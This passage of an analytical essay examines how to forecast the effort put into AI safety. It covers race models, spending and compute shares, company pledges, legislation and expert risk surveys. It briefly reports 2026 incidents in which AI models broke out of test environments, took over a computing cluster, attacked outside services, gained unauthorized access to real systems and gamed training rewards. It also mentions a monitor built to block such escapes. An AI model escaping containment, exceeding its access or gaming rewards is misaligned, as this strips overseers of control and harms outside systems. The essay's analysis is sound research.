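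*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with simpler arithmetic. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Let p be the chance that a newly built superintelligence is misaligned, W the value of winning and D the size of the loss from doom. If the rival pauses, pausing gives 0 and building gives (1 − p)W − pD. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* therefore puts the point at which pausing becomes better at:

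p = W/(W + D)

The threshold is 10% if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold, the race becomes a stag hunt, in which each side would rather pause as long as the other does. The p in this formula is a technical risk, so two governments with identical ambitions could behave differently because they disagree about how hard alignment is. *Against racing to AGI* points out that the national-interest argument for racing usually assumes that a rival is already racing or soon will be. In a stag hunt, the argument depends mostly on that assumption, because a country that expected its rival to pause would rather pause too.

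*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two countries whose capabilities can differ. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and finds that a joint moratorium can benefit both countries if they consider loss of control bad enough. They are most tempted to race when their capabilities are nearly equal. A country with a clear lead may prefer to pause, but the other may use the pause to overtake it.

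Some models give much less reason for hope. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors deploy early no matter how large the catastrophe could be, because the prospect of coming second removes the value of waiting. The results probably differ because waiting gives little protection against a disaster that a rival may cause anyway. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have more reason to wait, because a rival can see them slow down and respond to it.

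### Seeing what rivals are doing

Armstrong and colleagues find that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh, however, find that hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In their model, a firm may develop a system internally, and its rival discovers it only when the firm deploys it. The longer the delay before discovery, the larger the lead the firm can build before its rival reacts. When the danger is moderate, firms can sustain a safe pace only if this delay is short enough.

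These findings are compatible because the competitors use the information differently. In the earlier model each team chooses only once, so it can use information about a rival to judge how close the race is, but not to reward restraint. When firms keep making choices over time, each can make its own caution depend on what it sees the other do.

Even good monitoring may not be enough to bring about a pause. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who head their companies, both indicated they would favor a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this situation with firms that can stop but cannot restart. When each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops, and trust is low enough, the firms in every equilibrium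 continue until disaster strikes. Faster detection can also make things worse when trust is moderate, because a firm may wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

Gan considers a more extreme case than monitoring, in which every lab immediately publishes all its capability findings. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research increases the danger from all of them, so they slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs would publish late or keep some findings private, and foreign rivals could use what they published.

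### What the models take for granted

All these models assume a level of danger and predict how competitors would behave, so they can't show how dangerous AI is. Most also assume that the competitors agree about the danger, but real developers may disagree so much that the most optimistic one sets the pace for everyone else.

The models simplify effort in different ways. In Gan's model, labs cannot choose their own safety share or change speed partway through. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed, but safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. Firms in their model also lose only profits in a disaster, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier for firms that cared about wider losses. None of the models includes everything that might lead a company to slow down, such as a government order, a staff revolt or a frightening accident.

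No one has fitted these models to the past behavior of AI companies, so they cannot supply the probabilities in an effort forecast. When racing and restraint are both equilibria, the theory doesn't determine which will happen. The models are more useful for predicting how a change in the prize, the number of competitors or the danger would alter companies' incentives, though even these predictions can depend on the details. In Gan's model, if the full-speed takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, labs won't settle on 50% research however strong or weak the contest is.

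### Paying for safety out of self-interest

Developers may do a good deal of safety work without any agreement, because misaligned AI would hurt them too. An AI agent that falsified accounts or took dangerous shortcuts would cost the company using it money, much as a dishonest employee would. Customers would avoid unreliable products, so developers would have to improve them to compete. Pollution is different because nearly all the harm falls on people other than the polluter. Developers' spending on alignment will therefore depend partly on how much of the harm from failures falls on them and their customers.

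Gan's results give this argument some support. When arriving first brings no reward, labs that care only about their own value take 55 months and reduce the risk from 75% to 12%, even though each ignores the other two labs' losses. In the less dangerous version, they reduce it from 25% to about 10%. In both versions, self-interest would lead labs to reduce the risk substantially if competition for the prize did not outweigh it.

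The argument is weaker for failures that customers can't see. If a company can stop a model's visible misbehavior with a quick round of training, it has little commercial reason to spend months looking for the cause, and it would fall behind a rival that applied the quick fix if it did. But the quick fix might only hide the misalignment.

Defenders of the argument can reply that a model would have to hide its misbehavior almost perfectly, because otherwise some of it would cause expensive failures that companies would notice long before AI could take control. So a forecast of effort depends partly on the technical question of whether misalignment causes expensive failures before it becomes catastrophic. If it does, commercial pressure favors safety for much longer.

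The people building AI also have their own lives at stake, but this may affect their decisions less than one would expect. *Who Aligns the Alignment Researchers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, values a life at about $6.5 million, based on what people typically accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. For someone who thinks they have a 20% chance of dying because of misaligned AI, removing that risk would be worth $1.3 million, but hardly anyone could expect to remove it alone. If one person's work reduced the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, that would be worth $6,500 to them, and a modest pay rise for working on something else could outweigh it.

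## What is being invested and how future effort is forecast

A forecast of effort has to start with what people are already spending and promising, because models of competition can't determine whether rivals will race or hold back. The record for 2026 is incomplete. Anthropic has published more about its spending than most developers have, so much of the evidence describes one company that may not be typical.

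### People and money

About 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 worked on governance and other non-technical questions. A similar count for 2022 found about 300 and 100, but the 2025 count used a newer method that also gives higher numbers for earlier years, so the field probably grew more slowly than those figures suggest. The count misses people outside dedicated safety organizations. Of 954 AI safety papers counted so far in 2026, only 150 were linked to a known safety organization or funder. Research fellowship programs expect to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people this year, several times the number of existing technical researchers, though many of them may not find research jobs.

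There is no public count of capability researchers to compare with the 600. The nearest comparison is a count by Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. That is 3.4%, but the rest of the staff includes salespeople and lawyers, so it isn't the ratio of safety researchers to capability researchers. The companies also differ widely, with about 200 of the 373 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

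Donors gave roughly $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and will probably give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals include policy work and training for newcomers, and count some money twice because funders give through one another. More than half of the 2026 money will probably come from one funder, Coefficient Giving.

Capability spending is much larger. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and internal use. At that rate, all of this year's donations would cover less than two months of that work. Government spending on safety is smaller still. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give the federal center that tests AI models at least $84 million a year, about half a percent of what Anthropic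 would spend on computing in a year at the same rate.

Donations could soon rise much further. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) models what might happen once the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders can turn their shares into cash. It uses a narrower definition of safety funding, which gives only $220 million for 2025. In its main scenario, which Chuzeville does not present as a forecast, funding jumps from $410 million in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, 31 times its 2025 level. The field can put only $920 million of that to good use in the first year, about four times the 2025 level, and can't absorb the full amount until 2033.

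### Computing power

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides the most direct measure of a developer's effort. Safety received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was 12%. If AI-run research keeps that share as it takes over more of the work, the overall share will rise.

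Anthropic calls these estimates conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company also warned that some safety research depends more on people's expertise than on chips. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* notes that Anthropic's stock market filing doesn't include how much it spends on safety research. If the July week was typical, 6% of the $5.93 billion would be about $350 million in six months, but that is only a rough guess. No comparable share seems to be public for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

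The 6% is a share of research computing, while the 25% minimum the AI Futures Project proposed in August is a share of all computing. If about two-thirds of Anthropic's computing goes to research, training and internal use, safety gets about 4% of the total, roughly a sixth of the proposed minimum.

Any such figure depends on what counts as safety work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, recommend treating doubtful cases as capability work, since a company facing a limit on capability work would have a reason to relabel it as safety work. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want companies to log every job that runs on their chips, sort them into capability work and everything else, and publish independently audited totals. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work from January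 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by a year. They think a year would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use it to set up something more durable.

OpenAI's history shows why promises about computing power need checking. In July 2023 the company pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on aligning superintelligence. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that his team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. Even if OpenAI had kept the pledge, the promised amount would soon have been much less than 20% of the computing power the company was using.

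### Support for slowing down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies (over 1,300 by IFP's count) signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Signers may want the ability to slow down without wanting to slow down now. IFP calls "pacing" a vague term and describes a version of it in which AI would still improve much faster than it does today. A signature is therefore good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how many months of progress the signer would give up.

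Dario Amodei went further in his September 12 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for regulation and an industry-wide slowdown. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia argued that companies would pace AI safely on their own, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta recommended relying on independent evaluators. President Donald Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

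Amodei said his plan would slow the growth of capabilities without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead, according to the Israeli news report *אנתרופיק מציגה* in Globes. That probably makes the plan easier to support, but it also makes support weaker evidence that a company would accept a sacrifice, because a company can favor a slowdown that preserves its competitive position and still refuse to give up anything alone.

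On September 29, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, committing to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies develop AI.

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, also of OpenAI, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. OpenAI has accepted a small competitive disadvantage by publishing its own perplexity figures, which its chief scientist acknowledged give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

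The measure covers only the first stage of training. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that it barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from later stages. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which he published his company's figures and offered to collaborate. He also argued that the measure is easy to game and would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards. The two companies are now sharing information they could have kept secret, but they haven't agreed on what a limit would measure.

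Congress could make limits binding. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start. A full-speed takeoff also lasts 18 months in the AI Futures Project's example, so if the act passed when a takeoff began, most of its measures might not start until the takeoff was ending.

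Politics also matters to forecasts of future effort. Axios' *First look*, a July report on the AI Futures Project's plan to delay superintelligence, lists a gridlocked Congress, an administration that had only just accepted the idea of AI safety, and tensions with China among the obstacles.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some AI companies' policies allow them to relax their safety commitments if a competitor acts less safely. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly discloses the change and judges that it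 won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

These clauses are defensible for a single company, since its caution protects people less when someone else has already created the danger. But they make each company's standards depend on what the others do. Suppose each of five developers has a 20% chance of relaxing its standards for its own reasons. The chance that at least one does is 67%, and the others may then have grounds to relax theirs too. A forecaster who treated the five as independent would think it very unlikely that all of them would relax their standards.

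Anthropic's stock market filing supports the same conclusion. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company will let independent evaluators work inside it whatever its rivals do, but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research. But the filing also contains some evidence of restraint. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. A delay like that is more useful to a forecaster than an essay, because the company has to give something up.

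### From the record to a probability distribution

One way to start forecasting effort on AI safety is to look at how other industries responded to danger. Five months after the April 1986 Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. The 2003 SARS outbreak led to stricter international rules, agreed in 2005, for reporting disease outbreaks. Both responses were fast by diplomatic standards, but they made countries share information and did not make anyone slow down. Mengesha adds that the nuclear and health regimes built up trust over decades of practice, and there may not be time for that with AI. People also remember disasters that led to treaties more easily than those that led to nothing, so a base rate drawn from famous cases will probably be too high.

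Suppose these comparisons lead a forecaster to expect a 10% chance of an enforceable limit on the speed of frontier AI, provided no serious incident happens first. (All numbers in this example are invented.) Public support from company leaders should raise that estimate only to the extent that they would be less likely to express it if no limit were coming. If leaders would express support 90% of the time when a limit is coming and 60% of the time when it isn't, the odds improve by a factor of 1.5, from 1:9 to 1:6, and the probability rises to about 14%. OpenAI's 2023 pledge is a reason to keep the 60% high, because it showed that a company can make an impressive promise and not keep it.

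The forecaster then has to account for the possibility that an incident will change people's minds. The next table uses an assumed 50% chance of a serious incident.

| Outcome | Without a serious incident | After a serious incident | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable limit on speed | 14% | 30% | 22% |
| Voluntary slowdown of a few months | 25% | 35% | 30% |
| No slowdown | 61% | 35% | 48% |

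The forecaster would still have to convert each outcome into months of delay or researcher-years before combining it with a success curve. The odds of each outcome should also depend on how hard alignment is, because serious incidents are more likely if it is hard.

Other people's forecasts offer a check, though not always an independent one. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI Futures Project's blog, Marsh judged company-led development the most likely future and an international agreement the least likely. In July 2026, the project's own writers ranked a race as most likely and a verified slowdown as least likely, but Marsh had worked closely with them.

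### What followed the 2026 incidents

Many researchers expect governments to accept costly safety measures only after a harmful incident or a near miss. Incidents in the summer of 2026 partly tested this expectation. According to IFP, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together in July to break out of a test environment, take over one of the company's computing clusters and attack outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems in three incidents, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another case on August 4.

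The companies responded within weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. The company also built a monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a human. OpenAI paused some training, according to Ghaffary, and in September it promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorized behavior by its models.

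These steps took time, but they were meant to fix specific weaknesses so that work could resume. By the end of August, Anthropic had restarted its cybersecurity tests and most of its reinforcement learning. In September it released Claude Opus 5.5, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and only weeks after Amodei had called for a slowdown, as Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* points out.

Some of Anthropic's largest efforts came before the incidents. In February it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. It also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. The security effort began because Claude Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced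 attackers and because the company was using far more AI agents internally. So a developer can increase its effort in response to growing capabilities, before an accident happens.

That work probably reduced the danger. When Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments, the model broke out of a simulated test environment and attacked simulated outside systems. The company's public models misbehaved less in the same simulations. But the spring effort had paid too little attention to tests run by outside organizations, and the July 30 incidents happened in those tests.

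It is harder to say how much the incidents affected politics. "Pacing the Frontier" justified its request by citing the automation of AI research. Amodei's essay also appeared just after an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The accord followed in late September, but concern was already growing for several reasons, so it can't be attributed to the incidents alone.

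No enforceable limit on speed existed by early December, about four months after the disclosures, but this is only weak evidence that none will follow. Suppose a forecaster thought the incidents had a 30% chance of eventually leading to a limit, and that any such limit had a 25% chance of arriving by then. Seeing no limit should lower the 30% only to about 24%. The incidents also did far less harm than Chernobyl or SARS, so they can't show how governments would respond to a disaster on that scale.

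Mengesha gives one reason why even clear warnings might not be enough. In experiments modeled on climate change, players can avoid a collective disaster if together they contribute enough. When they don't know where the threshold for disaster is, cooperation collapses, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Similarly, after a model escapes, developers may be convinced that a threshold exists but still not know how close it is.

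### Effort relative to capability

AI development sped up during 2026, and concern about AI grew. According to Anthropic, as reported in The Decoder, the length of task that AI can reliably complete now doubles about every four months instead of every seven. IFP noted that Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August. But METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

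Safety effort is growing too, but public figures don't show whether it is keeping up. Anthropic's spending on computing power for training, research and internal use rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. No figure for safety's share in the earlier period is public. If safety received 6% in both periods, its computing budget also grew fivefold. If its share fell from 12% to 6%, its budget grew about two and a half times.

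Donations are on course to roughly triple in 2026, but Anthropic's total computing bill nearly quadrupled over a similar period. "Booming" and "falling behind" could therefore both be accurate descriptions of safety funding. Which one matters more depends on whether the work required grows with capability. If it does, a forecaster needs to know how safety's share is changing, which one week's data from one company can't show.

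## How survey questions mix difficulty with expected effort

Many of the AI risk figures people quote come from surveys of researchers. Most of these surveys ask for one overall probability without specifying how much safety work to assume, so each respondent has to guess.

### The wording of the largest survey

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts led the Expert Survey on Progress in AI in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues. They reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which appeared in a journal in 2025.

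Respondents answered one of three versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all also estimated how good or bad the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence" would be. The organizers defined that term as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

| What respondents estimated | Answers | Mean | Median |
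|---|---|---|---|
| The chance of "future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| The chance of "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| The chance of an extremely bad long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |

The phrase "future AI advances" covers every way that AI could cause a disaster, including terrorism and war, not just a loss of control to misaligned AI. It also doesn't specify how much safety work is done. The word "causing" applies both to a disaster that another month of testing would have prevented and to one that no amount of work could have prevented. The 100-year version adds a deadline, but society could make a huge safety effort in that century or almost none.

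"Human inability to control" AI is closer to catastrophe as defined here. People could be unable to control an AI system because nobody had found a method or because a developer in a hurry hadn't used one, even though the word "inability" sounds like a technical limit.

Losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so estimates for it should be no higher than estimates for AI advances in general. In 2023, they were about three percentage points higher on average, and the median was twice as high. The 2022 round produced the same pattern. Different people answered each version, but the organizers assigned the versions at random, and the gap between the 2023 averages is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a specific cause may have made disaster seem more likely.

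For the long-run question, the organizers told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. This rules out one form of effort, a permanent decision not to build it, but leaves open how much safety work is done first. Someone who thought a permanent ban was likely should give a higher figure here than on the other questions, yet the average was lower. Respondents had to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reduced the share they gave to the worst one.

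Like Ruth and Omar, two respondents could give the same answer for very different reasons. The published median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the general version ranged from 0% to 70%.

### What the organizers did hold fixed

The same survey shows that questions can separate what is possible from what people choose to do. The organizers called a task feasible for AI if one of the best-resourced labs could achieve it within a year, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. When they asked what pace of AI progress would make respondents most optimistic, they said to assume that any change in pace would affect all projects equally, so respondents didn't have to worry about one developer slowing down while its rivals kept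 going.

The survey's questions about the effect of effort covered only capabilities. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much researcher effort, or half as much funding. They were not asked how much danger would remain if safety research doubled.

Telling respondents what to assume might change their estimates a lot. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance on the automation of all occupations only by 2116, although the two events sound almost the same. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates are so far apart. One possible reason is that only the question about machine intelligence told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. But the question about occupations also followed several questions about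 particular jobs, so the missing condition may explain only part of the gap, or none of it.

The survey covered difficulty and effort separately, but the answers can't be combined. Some respondents read a summary of the alignment problem by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and 57% of them called it harder or much harder than other problems in AI. This doesn't show how much work alignment needs. About 70% of respondents to another question thought society should give safety research a higher priority, but people can want more research without expecting society to do it.

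### When the median doubles

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes a newer round of the survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The organizers invited 19,874 researchers and analyzed 1,580 responses. The median answer to the general version rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, and 26% at 25% or more. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, also gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18%.

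The doubling looks more dramatic than it is because people tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when only a few of them change their minds. If 51% of respondents say 5% and 49% say 10%, the median is 5%. If the two shares swap, the median becomes 10%, but the mean barely changes.

Even if researchers really became more worried, the survey can't show what worried them. The table below uses invented numbers to show different ways a person's overall estimate of 5% could change.

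| What the person learns | Risk with high effort | Risk with low effort | Chance of low effort | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 14% | 25% | 5% |
| Alignment is harder than it seemed | 4% | 28% | 25% | 10% |
| Developers will try less hard | 2% | 14% | 67% | 10% |
| Some of each | 3% | 17% | 50% | 10% |
| Alignment is harder, but developers will try much harder | 4% | 28% | 4% | 5% |

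All three people who reach 10% give the same survey answer. But learning that alignment is harder doubles the benefit of high effort, from 12 percentage points to 24, whereas learning that developers will try less hard leaves the benefit at 12 points and makes high effort less likely.

The last row shows that a median can also stay the same while opinions about both parts change. Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, thousands of people signed open letters about AI safety, and several governments began to consider regulation. The date by which researchers saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. Yet the medians for extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% for the general version and 10% for the control version. Greater worry about the time available may have offset greater optimism about effort, or most researchers may not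 have changed their minds about the danger.

Timing also makes the 2024 result harder to interpret. The 50% date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2047 to 2042. Someone could have raised their risk estimate only because there would be fewer years for safety work, without changing their view of how hard alignment is or how much work the world would do each year.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey's methods, Grace explains that almost all the questions have stayed the same so that results can be compared over time. New wording is therefore unlikely to have caused the rise, but the cause remains unclear. The respondents also changed between rounds. The newer round covered researchers who had published in 2023 rather than 2022, and about 10% of those invited replied, compared with 15% in the previous round.

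Other answers from the 2024 round only hint at whether researchers were judging difficulty or expected effort. The share of researchers who would prefer much slower progress rose from 5% to 9%, and 72% wanted more safety research. Someone might want both because they had lost faith in AI companies or because they had learned that alignment was harder than they thought. Researchers also gave these answers more than a year before the model escapes, company pledges and White House accord of 2026, so the answers don't reflect their reactions to those events.

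Comparisons are even less reliable when the wording changes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard that adapted the general version and added a note in parentheses containing the word "unimpeded". The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range. If the audience took the note to mean that nobody would restrain AI development, they were estimating the risk for only one kind of future. But nobody can tell how much of the difference between the surveys came from the note, because the audience had also chosen to attend an event about AI risk, they picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023.

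Asking what would cause a disaster doesn't separate difficulty from effort either. Kauk asked 241 language models the general version of the question, and their median answer was 10%. Kauk also had them choose the most likely main cause from four options. In 88% of answers, they chose the inherent difficulty of controlling agents much more intelligent than humans. Competition that pushes people to deploy unsafe AI came second, with 10%. But the catastrophe Omar fears requires both difficulty and lack of effort, because a method that takes years to get right would do no harm if developers were willing to wait. The 88% figure therefore doesn't show that difficulty matters far more than lack of effort. The models' answers are also weak evidence because, as Kauk points out, they probably repeat what people have written, including the results of earlier surveys.

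### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

People who work on AI safety give higher estimates, but surveys of them can be just as hard to interpret. In February 2026, organizers surveyed people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields. The 59 who agreed to share their answers publicly gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Half of the answers fell between 14% and 50%, and the range was 5% to 95%.

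The question doesn't mention AI. One respondent thought most of the danger came from the wider effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilization collapsed. Someone with this view could give a high estimate without thinking alignment was especially difficult. Another respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it.

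One survey respondent expected competition between companies and countries to lead to superintelligence, and couldn't see how humans would keep control of something so much more capable. The first belief is a forecast of what people will do, and the second is about how hard the problem is. Someone who held only one of these beliefs might give a much lower risk estimate.

The leaders also said which kinds of work most deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy and policy were among the most popular choices, while only 15% of respondents chose technical AI safety research. The leaders were choosing where extra resources would help most, so a field could rank low because it already had plenty of money. One respondent said they focused on which problems seemed most neglected. The answers therefore don't show that the leaders think the technical problem is manageable and the political one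 is not.

The results also describe a particular community. One critic pointed out that the organizers had chosen people partly for their views, then given them essays by prominent members of the same community. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the survey still found a wide range of opinion.

A short explanation can show what someone believes about effort, which a percentage alone can't. SMARTmania reports on interviews with current and former employees of leading AI companies. One of them, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. He thinks companies exaggerate how much the problem depends on coordination, because each could stop on its own. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work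 directly reduced the risk. So Irving thinks companies have more control over their own effort than they admit, and Nanda thinks extra technical work does some good.

### Bensinger's two questions

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of MIRI came closer to separating the two parts with a pair of questions. He sent them to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, including some at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the funder Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied.

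In both questions, Bensinger asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. The research question was about losses caused by humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research, while the misalignment question was about losses caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Both questions cover more than catastrophe as defined here, since a pleasant future that fell far short of what was possible might count as a loss.

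Bensinger set an extreme standard for "enough" research. He asked respondents to compare our future with that of a world as similar as possible to ours except for a huge civilizational effort on technical safety. For example, scientists might learn to run human minds on computers, so that 10,000 top researchers could work together for what felt to them like 200 years, well before anyone built AGI. He asked respondents to assume that this technology somehow changed nothing else.

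The imaginary project amounts to two million researcher-years, twice what Lifland expects under Plan A and about 200 times the middle estimate of all AI safety work done so far. Because it lasts 200 years, it also leaves time for discoveries that have to come one after another.

The median answers were 20% for the research question and 30% for the misalignment question. To see what the difference should measure, it helps to sort the possible losses into three groups:

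- A: losses from misaligned AI that the project would have prevented
- B: losses from misaligned AI that would have happened despite the project
- C: other losses that the project would have prevented

The answer to the research question should be A + C, and the answer to the misalignment question should be A + B. Subtracting gives:

misalignment answer − research answer = B − C

If C is close to zero, the difference is B, the risk from misaligned AI that would remain after an enormous amount of technical research. This is the high-effort end of the person's success-given-effort curve, expressed as risk. A person who answered 20% and 30% would think the project could remove two-thirds of the risk from misaligned AI, leaving 10 percentage points.

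But the difference between two medians may not be typical of individual respondents. Of the 44 respondents, 43 gave a single number for each question. Subtracting each person's research answer from their misalignment answer gives a median difference of 5 points and a mean of 10. Twenty-nine gave a higher answer to the misalignment question, nine gave the same answer to both, and five gave a higher answer to the research question.

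One technical researcher answered 92% to both questions, while another respondent answered 20% to the research question and 90% to the misalignment question. They almost agree about the overall danger from misaligned AI, but taken literally, their answers mean that the researcher thinks the project could prevent all of that danger and the other respondent thinks it could prevent less than a quarter of it.

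### What respondents thought they were answering

The comments show why readers should be careful about taking the answers literally. The respondent who answered 20% and 90% explained that technical research was necessary but not sufficient, and that many other things also needed a major effort. So the 70-point gap between their answers includes everything else that has to go right, such as developers using the results.

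A respondent who answered 25% and 30% pictured a very different world. They thought a civilization that paused everything for such a large project must be willing to give up a lot of competitiveness, and that this willingness would let people remove the vast majority of the risk. Bensinger had said to assume that nothing else changed, but this respondent treated the research as a sign of political will. In the terms used earlier, they were observing high effort instead of imagining setting it, as Bensinger wanted.

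These two people might agree on the facts. Both could believe that research alone removes little of the danger and that a willingness to slow down removes most of it. Their gaps would still differ by 65 points if only one of them thought the imaginary project included that willingness.

Several others raised the possibility that nobody would apply the solutions. A MIRI researcher who answered 26% and 66% gave three reasons for the gap. The developers of advanced AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, alignment might always make AI less capable, so that competition leads to disaster, or alignment might be impossible. Because the first two reasons depend on how developers behave, the 40-point gap can't be read as the researcher's estimate of how likely alignment is to be unsolvable.

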